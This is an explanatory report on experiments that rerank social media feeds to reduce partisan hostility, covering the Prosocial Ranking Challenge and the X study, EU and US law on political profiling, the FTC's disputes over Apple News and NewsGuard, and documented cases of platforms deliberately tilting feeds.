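The table compares each treated group with its control group. Feelings and emotions are measured on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers asked about them in short surveys that looked like posts, and asked again about feelings toward the other party the day after the experiment.

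| | Less AAPA | More AAPA |
|---|---|---|
| AAPA posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All the changes in feelings and emotions are statistically significant. The version published in *Science*, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), also reports a shift of two points in each direction, with no detectable difference between the parties.

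This is the clearest evidence so far that the hostility of a feed affects how people feel about their opponents. Participants probably didn't guess what the researchers wanted to hear, since 74% said the extension had not affected their experience and the rest rarely described the actual change. The size of the effect is less certain. For people who saw less AAPA, warmth could plausibly have increased by anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

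Based on the averages that Piccardi and colleagues report, people in the first experiment saw roughly 15 fewer AAPA posts a day and people in the second saw about four more, yet their feelings changed by about the same amount. Each added post may have had more effect than each removed one because the added posts were among the most hostile available, but the margins of error are so wide that the similarity could also be a coincidence.

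The drop of 15 posts a day may help explain why this experiment found an effect when the Meta studies did not. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert also draws this contrast, noting that changing a feed's ideological mix often does little, while targeting animosity has measurable effects. The expert warns against generalizing from a heated phase of an election and from users whose feeds were already full of politics.

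Anger and sadness changed while people were reading, but the differences were not significant in the survey afterwards, which asked how often they had felt each emotion over the past week. None of the other seven AAPA attitudes, such as support for partisan violence and for undemocratic practices, changed significantly after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Seeing fewer antidemocratic posts made people feel slightly warmer towards their opponents, but there is no good evidence that it made them more democratic.

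Piccardi and colleagues equate the shift with about three years of growth in American affective polarization. But that growth is usually measured by the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, and the released data show that the survey after the experiment asked only about the opposing party, although the one before it asked about both. The comparison is right only if people's feelings about their own party stayed the same, which the study did not measure.

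### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking systems that might improve relations between people with different politics. They tested three entries and two rankers of their own on Facebook, X and Reddit in an experiment called the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people, each randomly assigned to one of the five rankers or a control group.

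The rankers differ greatly in how much they need to know about politics.

| Ranker | What it favours or demotes | Political leaning it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Favours compassion, respect, curiosity, reasoning, affinity and personal stories | None |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Favours the same qualities and demotes insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar traits | None |
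| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that supporters of both parties should value | How an average supporter of each party would react |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the parties | Leaning of posts, sources and users |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets | Leaning of outlets |

The first two use classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit whose Perspective tool many websites use to detect abusive comments. The team had to drop one of the qualities it planned to favour, nuance, because the classifier was mostly detecting long comments. The second ranker, called Downrank Toxic from here on, scores each post by

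score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the average score for the six bridging qualities. P averages the scores for manipulative or divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and T averages those for toxicity, insults, identity attacks and threats.

A ranker that only rewards good qualities can promote a post that is both compassionate and abusive. Suppose a patient's moving account of a hospital closure ends by calling the other party's voters scum, and has B = 0.6, P = 0.5 and T = 0.7. A dry explanation of the same closure has B = 0.3, P = 0.1 and T = 0. Uprank Bridging uses only B, so it puts the patient's post first. Downrank Toxic puts the explanation first, because the explanation gets 0.3 − 0.05 − 0 = 0.25 and the patient's post gets 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.35 = 0.

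Diverse Approval has the same aim as Community Notes, but it uses a model to predict approval instead of collecting ratings from people. GPT-4o-mini estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post qualified if both estimates were at least 3, so one rated 5 and 2 failed. Its score was the lower of the two estimates. The team did not systematically check these estimates against the views of real Republicans and Democrats, so the ranker's weak results may be due more to errors in the estimates than to a flaw in the idea.

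Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of each feed. Its model looked for posts such as news that Texas was producing more solar energy than California, or a Democratic politician's rejection of reparations for slavery. It also compared users' survey answers on nine issues with the positions of posts and their sources. This helped it find posts that a user would disagree with from a source the user usually agreed with, and the reverse. Of the five rankers, this one comes closest to a full partisanship-aware model.

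Add News filled up to 15% of a person's feed with posts from a pool in which a quarter came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. It chose the posts most similar to those the platform had been showing that person, without trying to preserve the pool's balance. In the offline test described earlier, ranking YouTube videos by similarity favoured the viewer's own side, so some people may have received news from Add News that was less balanced than the pool.

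### A small fall in polarization

Stray and colleagues pooled all five rankers, as they had planned in advance, and found that their index of affective polarization, which combines thermometer and friendship questions, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. This drop is statistically significant but very small. On the thermometer questions alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, but this result is less certain than the index result because its margin of error just includes zero.

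The table gives the change for each ranker in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a result that is significant at the usual 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarization | Quality of user experience |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* |

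All five estimates point towards less polarization, which makes it less likely that the pooled result is due to chance. Their ranking is much less reliable, because each estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.02. The experiment therefore can't show that Downrank Toxic works better than Uprank Bridging, although the worked example suggests a reason why it might.

These results give little support to the idea that a ranker needs detailed political knowledge to reduce hostility. Downrank Toxic used none and did about as well as Add News, which needed only the leanings of outlets. Challenging Stereotypes used the most information about its users, and its estimated effect was less than half that of either. But the rankers also differed in how many posts they changed, when they started and how well their classifiers worked, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of political knowledge.

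About half of the fall in the index came from warmer feelings towards the other party, and the rest came from cooler feelings towards people's own party. Neither change is significant by itself, and only the first means less hostility between the parties.

This affects the comparison with the experiment on X. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees in that study and suggest that this line of research may be producing replicable results, but the two experiments agree more on the direction of the effect than on its size. The 2.1 degrees measures only the change in warmth towards the other party. If the thermometer ratings in their larger experiment divided in the same way as the index, warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees, a third as much.

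Social trust also rose, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no significant change in wellbeing, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence, or estimates of the other side's support for violence. People also did not become better at telling true headlines from false ones, even with Add News. Add News therefore reduced polarization without achieving its main purpose, which was to improve knowledge.

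The effect may depend on X. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X at all before the experiment, the pooled fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 and was no longer significant. Leaving out only those who used it for more than five minutes a week made no difference. The first result could reflect the smaller sample, so it's unclear whether these rankers reduce polarization among people who use only Facebook or Reddit.

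### Less time on Facebook, more on X

Stray and colleagues claim in their paper's title to reduce polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". The table shows the change in active minutes per day on each platform, again with asterisks marking significant results. In the browser, participants spent an average of about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit.

| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit |
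|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Downrank Toxic | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The promise holds for X with most of the rankers but not for Facebook. Downrank Toxic raised use of X by about 16% but cut Facebook use by about 7%, so a company that owns only Facebook would lose engagement. The researchers don't know why the platforms differ. Their more modest conclusion, that existing rankers can sometimes be changed to benefit society without reducing engagement, follows from the results on X.

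The pooled figures may describe only two of the five rankers. Stray and colleagues report changes of −0.37 minutes on Facebook, +0.32 on X and −0.20 on Reddit across all five, almost exactly what they report for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone. A simple average of the five rankers would give only +0.13 minutes on X. The difference is probably because the statistical model compares people on the same day of their treatment, and the control group's start date matches only those two rankers, which started a month before the others. If so, the pooled figures do not reflect Diverse Approval's loss of time on X.

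By a separate estimate, total time spent on all three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, which is not significant at the 5% level. For Downrank Toxic, the estimated loss is under 1%, but the margin of error allows for a loss of about 4%. A loss of that size may seem small to a researcher, but it could determine whether a company adopts the ranker if its advertising revenue depends on how long people use the platform.

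Other experiments found clearer drops in engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and people spent less time there and saw fewer advertisements. Two members of that team also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Their earlier experiment used a strict rule, hiding anything that the classifier expected at least two in ten people to find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Moving such posts down and putting better ones in their place may reduce engagement less than hiding them, but nobody has compared the two approaches in one experiment.

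In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant effect on engagement and suggested that any effect would be small. People who saw fewer AAPA posts spent an average of 42 minutes a day on X, compared with 47 in the control group, but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was due to chance. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that, in the published version, people who saw fewer AAPA posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. This need not mean that they enjoyed the posts less, since people who read fewer posts have fewer to like. In the 2024 analysis, people liked a smaller share of AAPA posts (4.6%) than of other political posts (5.2%).

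Reranking can worsen user experience as well as reduce time spent. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, an index of user experience fell by 0.038 standard deviations, more than polarization did. The index measured whether people had recently felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been negatively affected, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the fall.

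Stray and colleagues suggest that these two rankers may have replaced posts people valued with posts from accounts they did not follow. That can't be the whole explanation, because Diverse Approval also replaced posts and had almost no effect on user experience, while Add News removed nothing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* raises another possibility, that seeing more news about the other side is unpleasant even when it reduces polarization. The team also could not test the rankers on users and improve them before the experiment, as a company would. On present evidence, Downrank Toxic offers the best combination of results, since it reduced polarization without a significant loss in user experience or total time.

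### Whether a platform would get larger effects

The team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker, because it would also work on phones, people who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts, and publishers would have a reason to write differently.

The argument about phones has the best support. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent an average of only about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser. Many also used them on phones, where their feeds stayed the same. In the experiment on X, the researchers asked people to use only the web version, and participants had it open for an average of 44 minutes a day. That experiment also found a larger change in feelings towards the other party. The two studies measured time differently and changed feeds in different ways, so this is only weak evidence that spending more time on a changed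 feed has a larger effect.

The second reason is plausible, and the researchers cite earlier experiments in which less polarized users liked and shared less polarizing content. Like the Meta studies, these two experiments changed too few people's feeds to test it.

If compassion and personal stories raise a post's rank, some publishers will become more constructive, while others will add a touching story to the same attack. The classifiers have never been tested against people trying to fool them. Such attempts would probably weaken a ranker such as Uprank Bridging more than one that also demotes insults, but both might miss subtler contempt. Adopting such a ranker across a platform would also give everyone the worse user experience, and some people might leave or switch to another feed. The researchers' expectation is reasonable for the direct effect of a larger dose, but the long-run effect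 on a whole platform is unknown.

Some of the team are now building GreenEarth, a system that will let users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, choose feeds of this kind. This should show whether people want such a feed and keep using it on their phones. It will be less informative about the feed's effect on polarization, because people who choose a feed designed to reduce hostility probably differ from those who don't.

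### Who stayed, and how long the effects last

Both experiments lost many participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, though the researchers had hoped for about 12,000. They suspect that one cause was confusion about payment, which was five dollars for each of two surveys that were months away. The experiment on X was much shorter, and a much higher share of people finished it, 1,256 of the 1,662 who qualified.

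Everyone had an unchanged feed for at least the first 14 days, so the rankers didn't cause people to leave in the first week. After that, the treated and control groups answered surveys at almost the same rate, so dropout probably didn't create the difference between them. Dropout still limits whom the results describe, because people who stay in a study for months and answer long surveys may be more patient or more interested in politics than those who leave, who might respond differently to a ranker. The evidence on attitudes also comes from fewer than 9,386 people, because only 53% of them completed a survey after the experiment began.

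Both samples leaned left. About 62% of participants in the larger experiment and 66% in the experiment on X were Democrats or leaned Democratic. This would matter most if the rankers worked only on Democrats, and there is no sign of that. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, polarization fell by an estimated 0.026 standard deviations among Democrats and 0.032 among everyone else, a difference well within the margin of error. Both experiments could still have missed a small difference between the parties.

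Nobody knows whether the effects last, Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, a news release on the experiment on X. The researchers surveyed people only once after their feeds returned to normal, on the following day.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted longer and is described as running for six months, but much of the measured effect reflects weeks of exposure rather than months. The three rankers that add or replace posts started in October, and on Facebook only on 21 October. The first survey after that began on 29 October, so some people had seen a changed Facebook feed for barely a week. The main estimate combines this survey with one in January, and the earlier survey drew about one and a half times as many responses.

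The team describes the effects of changing a ranker as permanent and potentially compounding, unlike those of conversations, videos and other brief interventions, which narrow the thermometer gap by an average of 5.4 degrees but wear off. A platform can leave a ranker on indefinitely, so its effect may last even if each day's influence fades quickly. The evidence for compounding is much weaker. The longer experiment did not find a much larger effect than the ten-day experiment on X, as it should have if the benefit grew steadily, although its smaller daily dose may have hidden the growth. To find out, researchers would have to report the effect separately for each survey, then survey the same people again some months after switching the ranker off.

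## Laws, company practice and deliberate partisan use

News-ranking systems can raise or lower partisan hostility, so it matters who is allowed to build one that uses people's political views. In the European Union, the main legal question is whether a system holds data on individuals' political opinions. American law gives companies wide freedom to favour one political side in a feed and gives the government very little power to correct them.

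### Political opinions in EU law

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits companies from processing personal data that reveal someone's political opinions unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having clearly made the information public. A company therefore needs an exception to place a reader at 0.6 on a left-right scale, but not to label a newspaper article as right-leaning, because that label involves no information about the article's readers. Labelling a private person's post is a harder case because the label also describes the author.

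The EU's rule on sensitive data applies even if a platform guesses people's politics instead of asking. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data count as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from them. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that people don't make their interests public merely by visiting a website. It is less clear how the rule applies to embeddings that group conservatives together when the company has never labelled anyone's politics.

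Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to civic discourse and elections, as the civil-liberties group Liberties explains in *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse*. The Act doesn't define "civic discourse" or set a limit on polarization, so a company can largely decide for itself what the risk is. Under *Recital 94*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, companies should correct rankers that discriminate against vulnerable people, particularly where they personalize using sensitive data. The drafters evidently expected some personalization of this kind to be lawful.

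Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires these companies to offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or similar characteristics. This version doesn't have to be chronological, politically balanced or the default. A list of the country's most-replied-to posts would qualify, even if the "traitors" post from the first section were at the top.

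The European Commission can demand information about how ranking systems work. In October 2024 it asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok about their recommenders' role in risks to elections and civic discourse, according to DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*.

Paid political messages face much stricter rules under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. Advertisers may target people online only with data collected from them, and only if they have given separate, explicit consent to its use for political advertising. EUbusiness notes that the regulation bans profiling based on political opinions outright. The preamble, reproduced by Europalov in *Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) 2024/900* (2024),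 refers to both inferred and observed data. The rules also cover the algorithms that decide which users receive an advert.

The rules on political advertising do not cover the ordinary ranking of news. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* explains that the regulation does not apply to content under editorial responsibility or to opinions expressed in a personal capacity. The table shows how much depends on how a platform uses the same information.

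| What the platform does | Position in EU law |
|---|---|
| Labels a news article as right-leaning | No specific ban |
| Infers that a reader is conservative and ranks news accordingly | Needs explicit consent or another GDPR exception |
| Uses that inference to target a party's advert | Banned, even with consent |
| Ranks posts by national popularity, without personal data | Can serve as the option without profiling |

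Google and Meta responded to the advertising rules by ending political adverts in the EU. Parties there can still publish unpaid posts, whose reach depends on each platform's ranking system.

### Curation as protected speech in the United States

The United States has no general federal law against inferring people's political opinions, and its Constitution protects many decisions about what to put in a feed. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. The Texas law barred platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint.

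The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, as Facebook does in its main feed. A state may not override those choices to produce a mix of opinions it considers fairer.

The majority left open whether the same protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the company's own. Oddly, a platform that openly favours one party could therefore have a stronger constitutional claim than one whose ranker only predicts clicks. A platform whose ranker deliberately demotes insults would also have a strong claim.

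### The dispute over Apple News

In February 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Apple's chief executive about reports that Apple News promoted left-wing outlets and suppressed right-wing ones. The FTC enforces consumer-protection and competition law. According to Fortune's *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026), Ferguson wrote that the agency was not the "speech police" but argued that political curation could still harm consumers unlawfully.

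The FTC gives three ways this could happen. A company might break its own terms of service, or fail to disclose favouritism that users would not reasonably expect. It might also cause substantial harm that users can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. The first two depend on what Apple has led users to believe, and Ars Technica's *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News* (2026) notes that Ferguson cited no specific term that Apple had broken. The third could apply even to a company that was open about its preferences, which makes it the hardest to reconcile with *Moody*. *Speech, Section 5, and Some Curious Scribbling* (2026), a legal commentary from Truth on the Market, also questions the FTC's theory. According to Particle News, Apple replied publicly that the app carries more than 3,000 publications, including Fox News, and lets users follow or block outlets.

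The complaint began with the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative watchdog. Its staff recorded the top 20 Apple News stories once each morning and labeled each with its outlet's AllSides rating, according to NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion*. None of the 620 stories recorded in January 2026 came from a right-leaning outlet.

AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) blames the MRC's methods for the result. But AllSides found much the same in its own count, *Apple News Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025). Of 166 stories over two weeks in October 2025, 50% came from outlets on the left, 23% from the centre, 2% from the right and the rest from unrated outlets. AllSides counted only sections that are the same for every user, so personalization can't explain the imbalance.

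Both counts, however, use labels for the publisher rather than for each story. AllSides assigned to the left, for example, an NBC report on the Nobel Prize in physics and a CBS report on a hurricane. The figures are good evidence of which publishers get the traffic, but much weaker evidence that readers see left-wing arguments.

Quality standards might also explain the imbalance. Apple says its editors vet these stories for quality and accuracy, and some rating firms give right-leaning outlets lower marks. *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased* reports that Ad Fontes Media gives low ratings to 29% of right-leaning outlets and 2.9% of left-leaning ones. If an app started with 100 outlets on each side and dropped those with low ratings, about 97 would remain on the left and 71 on the right, so the left would make up 58% of the total. This filter alone would not produce the ratio of roughly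 20 to 1 or more in the AllSides count, though a stricter standard or a preference for large newsrooms could widen the gap.

None of this shows why Apple's editors chose the stories they did, and Weinzierl and Mastrine explicitly leave intent aside. People rather than an algorithm pick the stories in Apple's most prominent section, so this dispute is only partly about ranking systems.

Google News is more automated. AllSides found that 73% of its top articles in 2025 came from left-leaning outlets and 1% from right-leaning ones, according to Straight Arrow News' *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*. In July 2026 the MRC accused Apple and Google of keeping critical stories about El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, out of their top feeds. Google called the claim false and objected that the MRC had checked once a day from a single account,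 although Google News updates constantly and personalizes its results. The MRC replied that checking at other times made no meaningful difference, which doesn't address personalization. Straight Arrow News found no evidence that either company had reviewed and rejected any particular story.

The FTC's letter has led to no publicly known enforcement case against Apple. On 30 November 2026 the MRC's president asked Ferguson to investigate further, citing a 12-month count of 4,832 stories from left-leaning outlets and 81 from right-leaning ones, as Cornelio (2026) reports in *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News*. On the same day Apple named 25 news partners for its Siri assistant, including CNN, *The Washington Post* and the conservative channel Newsmax. Shalev (2026), in *Apple Puts Newsmax Inside Siri After Trump's FTC Warning*, presents Newsmax's inclusion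 alongside the FTC's warning, but the timing doesn't prove that the warning caused it.

### Who may rate news outlets

The FTC has gone further against the use of outlet ratings in advertising. Its main target has been NewsGuard, whose reliability scores researchers used to test whether outlets with politically mixed audiences produce better journalism. Before becoming chairman, Ferguson accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative media. In May 2025 the FTC ordered it to hand over records on its ratings, methods and clients.

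NewsGuard says it applies apolitical criteria. In its petition against the order, NewsGuard (2026) pointed out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative *Daily Caller* higher than the liberal *Daily Kos*. These examples show that politics alone doesn't determine the ratings, but a few chosen examples can't rule out that one side scores lower on average. Even a lower average wouldn't prove bias, because that side's outlets might be less reliable.

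NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before suing in February 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. It argued that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism. In April the FTC withdrew the demand, saying that a settlement with three advertising companies had made the records unnecessary. A judge then refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and the D.C. Circuit heard arguments on 6 October, as Law360 reports in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. No ruling has been reported since.

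The settlements may matter more than the demand did. The FTC alleges that from 2018 the biggest advertising agencies colluded on common "brand safety" standards, and that NewsGuard and others used the label "misinformation" to cut the income of outlets with disfavoured views. In the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), the advertising agency WPP accepted ten years of limits without admitting wrongdoing. It may not direct advertising using lists or ratings based on publishers' political viewpoints, which the order defines to include opinions about whether news reporting is true. It also may not rely on journalistic standards set by a third party. An advertiser can still ask for such a list, but WPP can't offer that list to other clients.

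The FTC says the six largest advertising agencies are all now under similar orders. The orders, which don't apply to feeds, restrict how agencies can use classifiers of political leaning to place adverts. They treat reliability scores much like political labels.

The FTC presents this as competition policy, arguing that rivals who agree on common standards stop competing over them. That argument is reasonable where agencies did collude. NewsGuard's lawyers say the government is using its power over mergers and lawsuits to cut a publisher off from its market. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* supports them, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. In August 2025, a court in a similar case blocked the FTC's demand for records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, and an appeals court kept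 the block in place that October (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025).

### What platforms say they do

Platforms' published policies mostly concern politics as a topic, not left and right. In February 2024 Meta stopped recommending political content on Instagram and Threads from accounts that users didn't follow. It reversed this in January 2025, saying it would recommend more political content based on signals such as what people like and view. Neither policy mentions party, but the second brings back a kind of personalization that can let a ranker learn partisanship without party labels.

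Meta has also been able to estimate users' political leanings directly, with a classifier that researchers used to study like-minded sources in 2020. In January 2022 it removed options that let advertisers target people by interests linked to political affiliation, but this did not remove its ability to infer users' leanings.

X, formerly Twitter, is the clearest example of a platform that recorded authors' party without an established effect on ranking. The code that Twitter published in 2023 marked whether an author was a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter's engineers said that they used these labels only to compare statistics between groups, and the company soon deleted them. If that account is right, deleting the labels made a partisan skew harder to detect but did nothing to prevent one.

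### Cases of deliberate tilting

There are several documented cases of deliberate intervention in feeds, but the evidence about motive varies widely. In February 2023 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the ranking scores of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl drew more views than Musk's. This is the best-documented case of an owner changing a ranker for personal benefit. The change favoured a person rather than a party, though that distinction matters less when the person campaigns for a candidate, as Musk did in 2024. Researchers also measured a conservative skew on X in the summer of 2023, but no one has traced it to any such instruction.

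A case at Facebook comes closer to partisan tilting. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that Facebook executives had worried in 2017 that a planned change to the feed would hurt right-leaning publishers too much. Engineers reportedly then revised the change so that it hurt left-leaning sites such as *Mother Jones* more than originally planned, and Mark Zuckerberg approved the result. Facebook denied intending to affect individual publishers. If the report is accurate, staff used their knowledge of outlets' politics to decide how the ranker should work, even if the finished formula contained no political term. They seem to have wanted to avoid accusations of bias, not to make users hostile to each other.

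Facebook also reduced the reach of a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop shortly before the 2020 election. Zuckerberg later said that the company should not have done so, and that it had been waiting for fact-checkers after warnings about Russian disinformation. The demotion was deliberate and helped one side, but this does not prove that Facebook intended to help that side.

In December 2024 a US appeals court upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok, partly because China might covertly manipulate its feed. The court acknowledged that the US government had no specific intelligence showing that China had done so in the United States.

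Outsiders can also skew a feed by supplying the signals that its ranker uses to promote posts. Romanian intelligence files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became highly active in support of the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu shortly before the first round of the 2024 presidential election. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the vote, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings over TikTok's handling of election risks. Who organized and paid for the campaign remains disputed.

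The best-established case of intent to divide is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. US prosecutors described its goal as sowing discord, and it ran pages for opposing camps, including both supporters and critics of the police. The agency chose audiences with Facebook's ordinary advertising tools and wrote posts to suit them. It had no control over Facebook's ranking system and did not need a classifier of political leaning.

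There is no public evidence that a company, campaign or government has put a classifier of political leaning into a ranker to divide people. The nearest example is an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, who added hostile posts from volunteers' own political side to their X feeds to measure the harm.

The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because a hidden tilt would be hard to recognize. X has withheld parts of its system, and most other platforms publish far less. Someone who wanted a divisive feed would not have to mention politics, since even the model that refused to rank videos by party favoured the viewer's side under a neutral prompt. A ranker tuned for angry replies could also divide users, and from outside it would look like any other ranker built for engagement. Showing that the division was intended would take internal messages, testimony from staff, or an inspection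 of the kind the Commission can order under the DSA.

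## Arguments for and against partisanship-aware ranking

Supporters of partisanship-aware models usually make three claims: that rankers already track political leaning through other signals, that nobody can find or correct a skew without estimating leaning, and that some rankers that use such estimates reduce hostility. Critics reply that a ranker can detect hostility without knowing anyone's party. The three claims differ in how well they are supported and in which uses of political information they justify. Measuring a feed's slant requires much less information about individuals than adjusting each person's feed to their politics.

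### Whether a ranker can be blind to politics

Deleting every party label may not stop a ranker from sorting people by politics, because models can learn political leanings from behaviour alone.

The size of this effect in real feeds is less certain. Piccardi and colleagues describe the filter-bubble loop, in which engaging with posts a user agrees with brings more of them, as a hypothesis with mixed support. YouTube's recommendations were less partisan than viewers' own choices, and on X, replying to objectionable posts could make a user's feed less one-sided and more irritating.

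The evidence undermines the common defence that a ranker without political labels must be politically neutral. It is a poor argument for adding labels, however, because someone who dislikes a ranker that has learned people's politics might prefer to remove that information. But removing it also takes political knowledge. For example, researchers who trained a news recommender to rely less on partisan wording needed labelled articles to find that wording. A developer can apparently keep political labels out of the running system, but still needs them to build and check it.

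### Finding a skew and correcting it

A partisan skew is a difference in how a ranker treats left-leaning and right-leaning material, so measuring it requires labelling items as one or the other. The labels need not come from an outside organisation. Community Notes, for example, infers a scale of viewpoints from patterns in people's ratings, though someone still has to read the notes at each end to check whether the scale represents party.

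An auditor can measure a platform's overall mix of posts without knowing any user's politics, but that mix can be misleading. If the platform shows half of its users only left-wing posts and the other half only right-wing posts, the overall mix still looks balanced. To detect this split, the auditor needs to know the political leanings of at least a sample of users.

Correcting a skew may take less political information than finding it. Suppose an audit shows that a ranker promotes one party's posts because they draw more angry replies. The company can lower the weight on replies, and the corrected formula will contain no political term. If the cause lies inside a large trained model, there may be no single weight to change, and the company might need a correction based on political leaning. The argument that estimating leaning is necessary is therefore much stronger for finding a skew than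 for correcting one.

### Reducing hostility without knowing anyone's party

The experiments on hostility give the weakest support for partisanship-aware ranking. Downrank Toxic and the ranker that demoted hostile posts on X both used only the text of posts, and rankers with more political information did not clearly do better. The critics are therefore right that some of the most successful rankers so far did not need to know about partisanship.

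Even so, a hostility classifier needs some political knowledge. To recognise partisan animosity, a language model has to identify "the woke left" and "the MAGA crowd" as names for political camps.

The reader's party can also matter. The feed built from Twitter users' stated preferences kept attacks on those users' political opponents. A designer who wants people to dislike their opponents less would most want to demote those attacks, and would need to know the reader's party to identify them. Demoting attacks on either side is simpler, since it requires no profile of the reader, but it affects more posts.

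An exploratory analysis by Piccardi and colleagues suggests that the text of posts contains much of the information such a ranker needs. People who saw a higher proportion of posts expressing partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation or biased evaluation of political facts felt colder towards the other party by the end of the study. This evidence is tentative because the researchers did not vary exposure to the three attitudes separately.

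### Disputed labels and uneven effects

People disagree about where the political centre is, and classifiers make many errors on individual articles. How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. Suppose 70% of the 10,000 political articles that a ranker promotes lean right and the rest lean left, and a classifier mislabels 20% of the articles on each side. An audit would count 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% as right-leaning. It would understate the skew but still detect it, and an auditor who knew the error rate could recover the true share:

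(0.62 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.7

A ranker that used the same labels would put 2,000 articles on the wrong political side, and knowing the error rate wouldn't reveal which ones. Labels that are good enough for an audit may therefore be too inaccurate for ranking.

An audit is less reliable if the classifier's errors mostly go in one direction. A classifier that mislabels 20% of left-leaning articles as right-leaning, and makes no other mistakes, would make an evenly split list appear 60% right-leaning. Auditors can reduce this risk by repeating the count with labels from organisations that disagree and publishing every result.

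Using hostility labels instead of leaning labels is also disputed. Crooked Timber's *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024) answers a critic who objects that "toxicity" has no agreed definition and that people sometimes use the word to avoid hard debates about democratic governance.

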